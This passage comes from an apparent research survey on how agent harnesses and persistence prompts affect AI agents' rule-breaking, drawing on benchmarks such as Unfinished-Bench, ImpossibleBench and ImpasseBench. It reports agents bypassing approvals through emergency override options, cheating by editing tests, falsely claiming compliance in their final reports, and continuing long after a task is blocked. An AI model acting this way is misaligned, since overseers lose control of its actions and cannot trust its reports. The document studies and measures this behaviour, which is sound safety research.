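METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in often, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a short report and offering to do more if the user wanted. In a persistence test, an evaluator might mistake such an ending for restraint, when the agent would have continued with minimal encouragement. METR also suspects that prompts telling the agents not to give up early would raise their scores moderately. Running a native harness unattended therefore differs somewhat from the setting its developer designed it for, and the obvious way to adapt it is to add harness-supplied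 persistence.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found much larger differences, including the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's harder questions. The study compared ReAct with two structured harnesses. One divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other has an executor follow a planner's plan. Opus did worst in ReAct, but ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of web search and no text editor. Opus's scores in the two structured harnesses, which had the same tools, were only about a point apart, at 84% and 82%. Much of the 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools.

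Claude Haiku 4.5 provides cleaner evidence that the loop itself can matter. It answered 51% of the harder questions correctly with the planner, actor and rater, but 24% with the planner and executor, using the same tools. (These figures exclude runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's API. With those runs counted as wrong, they are 43% and 22%.)

This result conflicts with METR's less than it appears to, because the tasks differ and so do the two harnesses called ReAct. METR chooses its harness on a small development set and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before the main runs, while the GAIA study deliberately used an unmodified default version. Minimal harnesses therefore vary, and an evaluator who uses one as a baseline should first show that the model can do the ordinary task in it. In the merge example, the ordinary task would be a version in which the second engineer has already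 approved the change.

Choosing a harness by its score is a problem in a persistence study because the harness may supply some of the persistence. In the GAIA study's planner-actor-rater harness, the rater reviews the actor's submitted answer, and if it decides that more work is needed, the harness starts another round. This is in effect a re-prompt written by another call to the same model. This harness scored best for Opus, so an evaluator choosing by score would have picked it.

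The same problem affects measurements of rule-breaking. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR added that cheating rates can depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks, as well as on the model's own propensities. The best harness for measuring a model's capabilities may be a poor choice for measuring its propensities.

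### Similar pass rates, different ways of stopping

Two harnesses can have nearly equal pass rates while their failed runs end in very different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using three open-source harnesses with largely the same system prompts. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Even this 8-point gap is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0 to 18 points.

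Vats and Golev also classified how each run ended:

| Harness and model | Solved | Stopped without declaring success | Declared success but failed the tests | Out of time | Out of turns | Crash or other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 23 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 17 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 25 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 22 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
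| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen | 25 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax | 21 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Some of the solved counts are one or two lower than the pass rates imply, probably because the classification puts any run with an error under that error, even if the tests passed.

With either model, agents in OpenHands-SDK rarely stopped without declaring success. They were more likely to declare success wrongly or run out of turns. Agents in Goose and OpenCode often stopped without declaring success. Vats and Golev attribute these patterns to the harness, and the similar results with both models support that conclusion. OpenHands-SDK differs more clearly from Goose and OpenCode than they do from each other. OpenCode also had no turn limit, only the 15-minute limit that applied to every run, so its "out of turns" count had to be zero.

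The zeros for false declarations of success should also be read with care. The classification counts a declaration only if the agent sent a formal finish signal, and it puts any other voluntary stop in the "stopped" column. If Goose and OpenCode normally end a run with plain text, a false message such as "I've fixed it" would be counted as "stopped". Vats and Golev interpret Goose's pattern as an honest admission of being stuck, but confirming that would require reading the final messages as well as the counts.

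Arjmandi's results with newer models also show that the harness can affect how runs stop while barely changing how many tasks are solved. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks, with each model attempting each task twice in its native harness and twice in a neutral one called deepagents. Opus solved 48.8% in its native harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, but it reached the 20-minute limit in 1 of 160 native runs and 32 of 160 neutral runs. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its native harness and 54.4% in the neutral one, and it reached the limit in no native runs and 7 neutral runs.

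This doesn't prove that the neutral harness made the models more persistent, because it was slower even on the runs that finished, and it used about twice as many tool calls with Opus. In 11 of Opus's 32 interrupted runs, the code already passed the tests at the cutoff, but the agent was still working. A fifth of the neutral runs were cut off before the agent stopped, so a safety evaluator can't tell whether it would have stopped in the next minute or started on something it shouldn't have.

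Token and tool-call counts can't replace a record of how runs end. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though its runs took only slightly more turns. In the GAIA study, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on the harder questions, compared with about 9 for the harness whose rater could send the actor back to work. An evaluator who ranked these two harnesses by tool calls would have judged ReAct more persistent, even though it had no such re-prompt.

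### When the minimal harness is unfamiliar to the model

A model that has learned to work in one kind of harness may behave oddly in another, and a stripped-down loop may be further from its training than a commercial product. OpenAI raised this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, deliberately used a generic harness to compare models fairly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained and long histories summarized. When it enabled both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

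OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect itself, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

These gains show that a simple harness can substantially affect the results. They don't show how much familiarity matters, because a better memory would probably help a model that had never trained with one. The harness's effect is a particular problem when measuring persistence. Suppose the harness in the merge example has dropped the company's guide from the context by turn 6. The model may then use the emergency option because it no longer has the rule. If the harness has dropped the failed merge instead, the model may attempt the same merge again.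 In a log, either action could look like an agent refusing to accept that it was blocked.

Other evidence suggests that a model doesn't need its own developer's harness to do well. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in Codex than in METR's harness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode. Averaged over three runs, Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, but it also scored 0.046 higher in OpenCode, which wasn't built specifically for it. Most of the gain in the native harness therefore can't be due to Kimi's fit with that harness. However, these tests all measure ability, and an unfamiliar harness could affect a model's tendency to break rules more than it affects its scores.

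A sensible compromise is a baseline harness that leaves out completion instructions and re-prompts but keeps the model's normal context handling. With OpenAI's models, this doesn't require Codex or its prompts, because the Responses API makes retained reasoning and summarization available to any harness. The drawback is that the harness is no longer identical for every model, since providers handle context differently.

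An evaluator who wants to compare models can run both versions, as ARC Prize does, as long as nobody compares a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people repeated a comparison of this kind, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and notes that TNW had printed it too. If the agent breaks a rule by misusing the emergency option about equally often in both versions, missing context is unlikely to be the reason. If it does so only in the version that discards context, the evaluator should check whether the rule was still in the context before concluding anything about the model's propensity.

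## Measuring how much persistence the harness adds

Once an evaluator has a baseline harness without completion instructions or re-prompts, they can add these and measure how much the rate of rule-breaking changes. Lee and colleagues designed Unfinished-Bench, published in November 2026, to estimate this difference. Most of the choices they faced will come up in any study of the persistence a harness adds.

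### Building the matched pairs

The benchmark has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a payments company, a regional health system and a university. In each scenario, the user asks for a task the agent can complete only by touching a protected item, such as records under a legal hold or another team's running job. The agent can do part of the work within the rules, but then it must either stop and report or break the rule to finish.

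Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to, and the work tools show whether the item falls under it. In the second, the user states the same rule in the request. The third has no rule, and circumstances permit the same action.

The version without a rule is meant to detect excessive caution, but it also detects inability to do the task. Ten of the 12 models took the permitted action in at least 84% of these runs, but gpt-oss-20b did so in only 64% and often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent compliance in the other versions is a failure to do the task.

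Each version also comes in two variants with different names, amounts and wording, which makes 194 tasks per version. Every model attempted each of the 388 tasks that contain a rule twice, once without persistence and once with it, to form a matched pair. In the runs without persistence, the researchers removed the completion instructions from Hermes Agent's default prompt and ended the run when the agent stopped. In the runs with persistence, they kept those instructions, added a sentence to the request about seeing the task through, and allowed up to six re-prompts. Including the runs that had no rule and a smaller test of the re-prompts, there were 1,164 runs per model and 13,968 in total.

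Code did all the scoring by checking the tools' logs and the server's final state for a change to the protected item. The agent's own account did not affect the score. A language model reviewed 178 of the violations and found that in 60 of them, the agent's final report claimed that it had complied.

### How many violations persistence added

When the rule was in a document, persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user had stated the rule, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%, which is a smaller increase in percentage points but nearly double the original rate. Persistence raised the rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of those increases were statistically significant.

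The rule's position affected the violation rate more than persistence did. Without persistence, the same models broke the same rules about seven times as often when the rule was in a document as when the user stated it. A harness that copies the relevant rule into the request might therefore reduce violations more than one that drops its re-prompts. Lee and colleagues didn't test that kind of harness, though, and a model may give less weight to a rule that software inserts than to one in the user's own words.

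The average also covers very different kinds of task. The merge example belongs to the benchmark's restriction-bypass category, in which the agent uses an emergency path to skip an approval or a review. Persistence had its largest effect there, with violations of document rules rising from 28.6% to 50.9%. In the data-leakage tasks they rose only from 42.9% to 46.1%, which could be chance. The categories differ in how the tasks work as well as in the type of risk (some offer an emergency option more often, for example), so the small rise isn't evidence that persistence is harmless when the risk is a data leak.

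The pairs can also be counted individually. In 439 of them, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence. It would be easy to report that persistence caused 439 violations, but that would be too high, because in other pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence. The per-model results allow a count of both kinds:

| Position of the rule | Pairs | Violated only with persistence | Violated only without persistence | Net increase |
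|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a document | 2,328 | 316 | 49 | 267 |
| Stated by the user | 2,328 | 123 | 34 | 89 |
| Total | 4,656 | 439 | 83 | 356 |

The change in the rates reflects the net increase of 356. The rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for document rules (267 / 2,328) and by 3.8 points for rules the user stated (89 / 2,328).

Pairs can differ by chance because each model attempted each task only once per condition. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in half of its runs, with or without persistence. A quarter of its pairs would show a violation only with persistence, and another quarter only without it. An evaluator who counted only the first group would report a large effect when the harness had none. The results for gpt-oss-20b on rules the user had stated were close to this, since 11 pairs differed in one direction and 12 in the other. For gpt-oss-120b on document rules, the counts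 were 50 and 2, which chance can't plausibly explain.

To learn which particular tasks persistence makes dangerous, an evaluator would have to run each one many times. If the aim is an average, running many tasks once each is a reasonable use of a limited number of runs, and having 97 scenarios makes the average less dependent on any one of them.

### More pressure or more opportunities

Persistence also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41 and the median number of model calls from 18 to 40. An agent that takes twice as many actions has more opportunities to break a rule, even if it is no more likely to break one at any given step.

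The reviewed violations suggest that both explanations play a part. The most common route, taken in 52 of the 178 violations, was to use an emergency or override option after the normal path was blocked, which is the kind of persistence most people worry about. But in 37 cases the agent ran the forbidden action as a test or by mistake, and a longer run could produce more of those even if the agent were no more willing to break the rules.

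Not knowing the rule explains very few of the violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 violations that the language model reviewed, the agent had also written the rule down before acting.

When agents gave reasons for breaking the rule, 83% cited the user's goal, 42% the completion sentence in the opening request and 37% the re-prompt. Some cited more than one reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. The reviewed violations came from the 439 pairs, so some are probably chance differences rather than effects of persistence.

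### The same harness with different models

With persistence on, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Without it, six models already had rates between 50% and 66%, while the other six had rates between 0.5% and 6.2%. The gap between these two groups is far larger than the effect of persistence on any model.

Hermes Agent's default completion instructions differ between models. These differences can't explain the gap in the runs without persistence, because the researchers removed the instructions for every model in those runs. But the differences may have affected how much each model changed when persistence was switched on, since some models then received more urging than others.

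The effect ranged from an increase of 24.7 points for gpt-oss-120b to a decrease of 1.5 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could be due to chance. GLM 5.3 went from one violation in 194 tasks to two. The 11.5-point average therefore depends on which 12 models were in the study, and would poorly predict the effect for almost any one of them. For models with low rates, a ratio may be more informative than a difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose to about two and a half times its original level, from 5.7% to 14.4%, though its increase of 8.8 points was much smaller than gpt-oss-120b's.

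### Separating completion instructions from re-prompts

So far, "persistence" has meant completion instructions and re-prompts together. A developer who wants to keep the useful part needs to know which of them causes the violations. Re-prompts could cause violations by giving the agent another turn or by telling it to continue.

To test the effect of the extra turn alone, Lee and colleagues ran a "marker-only" ablation on half of the tasks. They removed the completion instructions, so whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent only the marker line that identifies an automated message. Averaged over the models, the violation rate for document rules was 33.0%, compared with 31.8% on the same tasks without persistence. For rules the user had stated, the rates were 4.6% and 4.5%.

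Only one of the 24 comparisons was statistically significant, an increase of 12.4 points for gpt-oss-120b on document rules. About one in 24 tests should reach significance by chance, so this increase may not be a real effect. But each comparison used just 97 pairs and could have missed an effect of several points. The median run had only two more tool calls than a run without persistence, so agents that received the bare marker seldom did much with the extra turn. Telling the agent to continue appears to matter more than giving it an extra turn.

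The experiment covered three of the six possible combinations. The table gives the violation rates for document rules:

| | Nothing sent after a stop | Marker line only | Marker line and instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without completion instructions | 32.2% | 33.0% (half of the tasks) | Not run |
| With completion instructions | Not run | Not run | 43.6% |

The researchers partly addressed this gap by checking when the violations happened. Of the 439 pairs with a violation only under persistence, 219 had the violation before any re-prompt, when the agent had received only the completion instructions. The other 220 had it after at least one re-prompt. The researchers concluded that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations.

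That conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because of the chance differences. A run without persistence ends when the agent first stops, so any violation must happen before then. If a violation in a run with persistence would have happened anyway, it will also tend to come early. The chance differences among the 439 pairs therefore probably fall mostly in the early half, which makes the completion instructions look more important than they are.

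The published counts allow a rough correction. Until the first re-prompt arrives, a run with persistence is almost the same as a run with completion instructions alone. If an evaluator cut every run with persistence off at that point and compared it with its paired run without persistence, only the shortened run would contain a violation in 219 pairs, and only the run without persistence would in at least 83. The completion instructions alone therefore produced a net increase of at most 136 violations. Re-prompts account for the rest of the net increase of 356, which is at least 220 violations, or about 62%.

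This correction is subject to sampling error. The shortened runs also would not exactly match a true completion-instruction condition, because the harness treated waiting as stopping when persistence was on. But the correction shows that the missing condition in the lower left of the table takes little work to approximate. An evaluator with the full logs could get a direct estimate by counting every violation before the first re-prompt.

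The logs can't fill in the missing upper-right condition because the agents that broke a rule after a re-prompt had also been told at the start not to stop until the task was done. The re-prompts might have had the same effect without that instruction, or they might have worked mainly as reminders of it. The marker-only runs don't show which is true because they included neither the completion instructions nor the request to continue.

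The timing also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because only an agent that stops short of the goal receives a re-prompt. The early and late groups therefore contain different agents and different tasks. Four of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 19 violations of document rules came early, compared with 11 of Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next's 13 violations of rules the user had stated. The two models may differ only in how soon they stop, so this comparison does not show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is more sensitive to re-prompts and Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next to completion instructions.

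Randomising each component avoids these problems. An evaluator would randomly assign completion instructions to half of the runs and, separately, re-prompts to half. This produces four conditions, and neither the agent's behaviour nor the task's difficulty affects which runs receive which component. Comparing the conditions shows what each component does alone and whether their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Running all four conditions on every matched task would work equally well. The marker-only test took 2,328 runs. Testing re-prompts without completion instructions would have needed about as many for the same precision, although each run would probably have been longer.

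### Why the 32.2% is not the model's own rate

Persistence added 11.5 points, but the 32.2% measured without it also depended on the harness. Those runs still took place in Hermes Agent, with its loop, its tools and a system prompt that encouraged a to-do list. In many tasks the work tools also offered an emergency option that accepted any stated reason. If that option had worked only in a real emergency, the rate would have fallen with no change to any model.

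The tasks also contribute to the violation rate, because the agent could not reach an approver and full success always required a violation. Lee and colleagues designed them this way to study conflicts between goals and rules, but ordinary office work contains fewer such conflicts. When the user stated the rule, the rate was much lower, at 4.7%, with the same models and harness. This gives no basis for treating either rate as a property of the models alone. Measuring the persistence that remains when the harness does not prompt it is a separate problem.

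Even the 11.5 points may include more than persistence. The completion instructions the researchers removed from the default prompt also tell the model to use its tools instead of describing what it would do. Agents in the baseline therefore had less encouragement both to act at all and to continue.

A smaller study by the same group, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), instead left Hermes Agent's default completion instructions in place in both conditions. In the version tested, the switch that removes those instructions also removes advice on working competently, such as checking a result before finishing, so using it would have confounded persistence with ability. The conditions differed only in an added completion sentence and up to six re-prompts. With these additions, violations across four models rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

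That 29-point increase is much larger than the one in Unfinished-Bench, even though the baseline already contained some urging. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the smaller study had only three, though it ran each one 16 times per model and condition. It measured the effect of a developer adding more urging to a product that already has some, whereas Unfinished-Bench estimates the effect of the whole harness.

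The smaller study also measured how the persistence devices affect solution quality. On ten difficult optimisation problems, three open models averaged a solution quality of 0.628 in the default harness. With the completion sentence added, quality was 0.650 before the first re-prompt and 0.780 after the sixth. Most of the gain came from the re-prompts, and it had levelled off by the fourth. A developer could probably cap re-prompts at four without losing much quality, but nobody has shown whether that would reduce the violations.

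The effect of the persistence devices also depended on the user. Among the three open models, the violation rate was 38.9% in the default harness and 68.8% with the devices added. With the devices still on, the rate was 41.7% when a simulated user regularly asked the agent to justify its last action, and 65.3% when the user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on. Both of these conditions also required the agent to wait for sign-off before its first change, so they differ from the unattended runs in more than the conversation, but what the user said is the main difference between the two.

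### Limits of one harness and twelve open models

Lee and colleagues note that they ran Unfinished-Bench with only one harness and tested no proprietary models and no models trained for long runs. A model trained for long runs might persist without any urging, so the difference between the two conditions could be small even if the agent system was dangerous in both. A small harness effect should therefore never be reported without the baseline rate. Measuring trained persistence requires comparing models instead of harness settings.

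The smaller study partly fills the gap on proprietary models, since one of its four models, GPT-5.6-luna, was commercial. It broke rules in none of its 48 runs with the default harness and in 13 of 48 with the added persistence. Eleven of those 13 runs were in a single task, where the agent had to bring a record store under its size limit without deleting records under a legal hold. In another task, which tested whether the agent would deploy software without the release manager's approval, the model never did so in either condition. A model that breaks no rules with the default harness may therefore still break them under pressure, but one task is weak evidence of how proprietary models behave in general.

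### Earlier results on cheating in coding tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), an earlier benchmark, found that the harness also affects whether agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. It altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no honest program could pass, either by changing the answer a test expects or by adding a second test that contradicts the first. The prompt told models not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test conflicted with the task description. An agent that passes has therefore cheated, for example by editing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer the test expects.

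Zhong and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in a minimal and a fuller harness. On tasks from SWE-bench, agents in the fuller harness cheated more and also solved more of the unaltered tasks. On shorter programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, most models again cheated more in the fuller harness, with OpenAI's o3 as the main exception. Some models cheated more in the fuller harness even though they solved fewer of the unaltered puzzles in it, so greater ability doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers suspect that developers mostly train models in harnesses with tools, which makes the models more inclined to cheat in similar setups.

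The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because several things changed at once. For the puzzles, the minimal harness had no tools and allowed 10 turns, while the fuller one had four kinds of tool and allowed 25. Only the fuller harness's prompt described the test file as containing "the test cases that your implementation must pass" and instructed the model to keep iterating when tests failed. Both lines are close to completion instructions, so some of the additional cheating may come from persistence that the harness added.

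Repeated submissions are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a re-prompt. After a failed submission, the harness returns the failed tests and lets the agent try again, up to 10 times. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the version with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But the cheating rate includes only successful attempts to cheat, so it could rise even if agents' willingness to cheat never changed. An agent whose first attempt at cheating fails would count as honest if allowed one submission, but as a cheat if allowed several and a later attempt worked.

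Giving agents a way to stop made a much larger difference. The prompt told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the harness required a fixed number of turns, so following that instruction did not end the run. When agents could end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. As with re-prompts in Unfinished-Bench, the effect of the harness change varied widely between models.

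Prompt wording alone could matter as much. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in over 85% of tasks when the loosest prompt asked it to pass all tests, and almost as often when a prompt omitted that request. It cheated in 1% when the strictest prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Permission to stop thus reduced cheating far more than removing the pressure to finish did. Wording had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

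These results are a year old and come from models that developers have since replaced. Later studies have used the benchmark for other questions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on the puzzles rose from 3% to 38% after training that rewarded cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the puzzles on newer Claude models and found that cheating did not tend to follow longer streaks of failed tests. This is some evidence against the idea that repeated failure drives cheating, but Ghosh did not vary the harness or the number of submissions. Neither study shows whether harness type and repeated submissions affect current models as much.

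## Measuring the persistence that remains when the harness does not urge it

Unfinished-Bench compared harness settings within each model. To measure how much an agent persists without urging, an evaluator can instead hold the harness fixed, block the task and compare models. In the merge example, the evaluator would make sure the second engineer is away, give several models the same tools and step budget, never send them a message to continue, and measure how long each keeps working after learning that it needs the approval.

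As with any baseline harness, the models must be able to do the task when nothing blocks it, and they need an honest way to stop. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand when further effort stops being reasonable. It is diligent for an agent to try a blocked merge, read the error and look for someone who could approve it, but not to keep trying for another sixty calls. A total count of calls can't separate the two behaviors, because some agents take longer to reach the obstacle.

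### Blocking tasks that agents could otherwise do

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called ImpasseBench. It uses 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects, each with one of 12 faults added to its environment. Six of the faults are persistent barriers that the agent is supposed to need outside help to remove, such as read-only source files, a full disk or a missing package. Three others prevent testing but still let the agent write and save a repair. Two are temporary and clear if the agent retries. In the last condition, the bug the agent is asked to fix no longer exists.

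Including both persistent barriers and temporary faults prevents a model from scoring well through a simple habit. A model that quits at the first error would fail on the temporary faults, and one that never quits would fail on the persistent barriers.

All the agents worked in the same harness, with one tool for running commands, one for editing files and one called task_complete for submitting the result. An agent could mark its submission as unverified and explain why, so it could stop honestly without having solved the task. Runs were limited to 80 steps. In the basic harness, 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary fault finished within 80 steps, so the limit rarely cut normal work short.

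Eight models attempted each applicable combination of task and fault twice, once in this basic harness and once with an added tool for asking a human for help. The study produced 19,371 runs, nearly all of them in matched pairs.

### The step at which the agent has seen enough

In each run, Chen and colleagues marked the step at which the agent's tool results contained sufficient evidence of the fault. They used fixed rules for this instead of a language model's judgment, and the agent never saw the rules. For the infrastructure faults that don't clear by themselves, the step can be written as

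$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \ell(t) \ge k,\ d(t) = 1,\ r(t) = 1\,\}.$$

The length of the longest streak of calls up to step $t$ that failed with the expected error is $\ell(t)$, and $k$ is the length the rule requires. The value of $d(t)$ becomes 1 once a tool result has revealed the cause, and $r(t)$ becomes 1 once any required attempt at recovery has failed.

For a read-only disk, a single error message is enough because it includes the cause. A lost sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version returns the same error twice before it clears. A missing package is the only fault for which the agent must also have tried to fix the problem by installing or downloading the package. In the merge example, the agent would reach this step on turn 2, when it has read the guide and the merge tool has reported a missing approval.

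The rule shows what the agent could have known at that step, but not that the agent drew the right conclusion or that all further work was pointless. In one run with a missing package, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash met the rule at step 3 and made 77 more calls, including edits to the source code and attempts to replace the package. A programmer might reasonably try the same things for a while.

The exact step can also be debatable. In one run, the agent could not write to the source files. It had sufficient evidence at step 5 according to the paper's introduction, but at step 13 according to the appendix. The agent carried on to step 80, so the choice makes little difference to the result.

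### How long eight models continued

Under the persistent barriers, agents in the basic harness collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. On average, they had it after about 7.5 steps and then made 38.9 more tool calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% continued to the limit, so the average number of further calls would probably have been higher with a larger budget.

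These averages combine models that behaved very differently. In each row below, the first column of figures comes from 102 runs without a fault, and the other columns come from 543 runs with persistent barriers. Figures are for the basic harness unless labeled otherwise.

| Model | Solved without a fault | Calls after sufficient evidence | Reached the limit | Reached the limit with the help tool | Made an unsafe request |
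|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | 41% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | 49% | 12% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | 90% | 26% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | 87% | 14% | 3.3% |

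Ability doesn't explain the pattern, because the two strongest and the two weakest models almost never reached the limit. Slowness doesn't explain it either, because Haiku reached the limit in only 4.9% of runs and Kimi in 1.0% when the environment had no fault.

Models from the same developer were fairly similar, even when they differed in size. Three such pairs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a developer's training affects when a model stops. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think so. The coding agents tested scored 75–89% with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to notice that something was unclear and ask about it. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour during training, can close this gap. If so, knowing when to ask for help depends at least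 partly on the weights.

A model's persistence also depended on what blocked it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the limit in 4% of runs when a persistent fault prevented only testing, but in 55% when the bug no longer existed. The figures for Haiku were 34% and 36%, so it was much more persistent than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first case but less persistent in the second. Evaluators comparing the two models' persistence therefore need to specify the obstacle as well as the harness.

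Models also differ in when they stop on other kinds of task. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, limited each run to 150 actions. Inkling used all 150 in 54% of its runs, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 33%. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit.

On that benchmark, however, the most common mistake was stopping early. In 71% of the incomplete runs, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also quick to stop there, while Gemini 3.5 Flash ran to the limit in half of its blocked ImpasseBench runs. The versions, tasks and harnesses all differ, so neither result supports a general claim about how persistent Gemini Flash models are.

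### Checking the harness for hidden urging

The ImpasseBench results measure persistence without urging only if the harness did not urge the models on, and one of the harness's rules raises doubt about this. The harness ends a run only after three replies in a row without a tool call, so an agent that just writes "I cannot edit this file" gets another turn. The appendix gives this rule, but the paper doesn't print the system prompt or any message that comes with the extra turn. Either could contain an instruction to finish the task.

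The published counts limit how much the extra turns can explain. In the runs used for the main comparison, all 1,454 that ended at a limit in the basic harness had used all 80 steps, and none ended with three text-only replies. An agent could still have written one or two such replies and then resumed. But if Kimi collected sufficient evidence when the average agent did, it had about 72 steps left and made 67.9 tool calls in them, so only a few steps per run could have been text-only replies. Kimi mostly kept calling tools without trying to stop, and Haiku's figures are similar.

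The system prompt is harder to rule out. All the models worked under the same instructions, so a completion instruction could not by itself explain why Kimi reached the limit and Sol did not. But Lee and colleagues found that completion instructions and re-prompts can affect models very differently, so one sentence in the prompt could have raised Kimi's rate a lot without changing Sol's. Chen and colleagues plan to release the harness and all the runs, which should let other researchers check the prompt and count the text-only replies.

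### Adding a way to ask for help

In the second version of the harness, the agent could also call a tool named escalate_to_human. Calling it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, what the agent had tried and what help it needed. The researchers instructed the agent to use the tool for lasting infrastructure problems that it could not resolve itself.

The agents took just as long as before to collect sufficient evidence, but the average number of further calls they made fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

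Agents could already stop by calling task_complete, but doing so indicates that the agent considers the task finished. An agent that could not change a single line of code may not have seen that as an option, which may explain why a second way to stop made such a difference. The new instruction also made it clear that handing over the task was acceptable. Because the researchers added the tool and the instruction together, their experiment can't show which mattered more. Testing the instruction without the tool, by telling agents to report lasting problems through task_complete, would help to separate their effects.

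The share of runs that ended at the limit changed little for four models. The two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, never reached the limit, so their rate could not fall. They still used the tool in more than 90% of runs, and it reduced Terra's further calls from 10.4 to 1.6 and Sol's from 11.1 to 4.2. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool to file a ticket in only 19.7% of runs, and its further calls barely changed. It usually submitted its work as unverified, which the scoring rules accepted as a proper ending in 96.5% of its runs in the basic harness. Qwen3-Coder 480B used the tool in about half of its runs, and its further calls fell only slightly.

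The results support each side of the dispute on a different claim. In the basic harness, the models had the same tools, tasks and budget, so the gap between 0% and 90% must come from the models or from how their providers run them. But Kimi K2.5 can stop when it is blocked. With one more tool and an instruction to use it, its rate of limit endings fell from 87% to 14%.

Haiku still ran to the limit in 26% of runs when it had the tool and explicit permission to stop, compared with 90% without the tool. The 26% is better evidence of reluctance to stop, because some of the 90% may reflect uncertainty about whether stopping was allowed. But the 26% isn't a neutral measurement either, because the instruction encourages agents to hand over. Evaluators should therefore report both rates.

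### Persistence and unsafe requests

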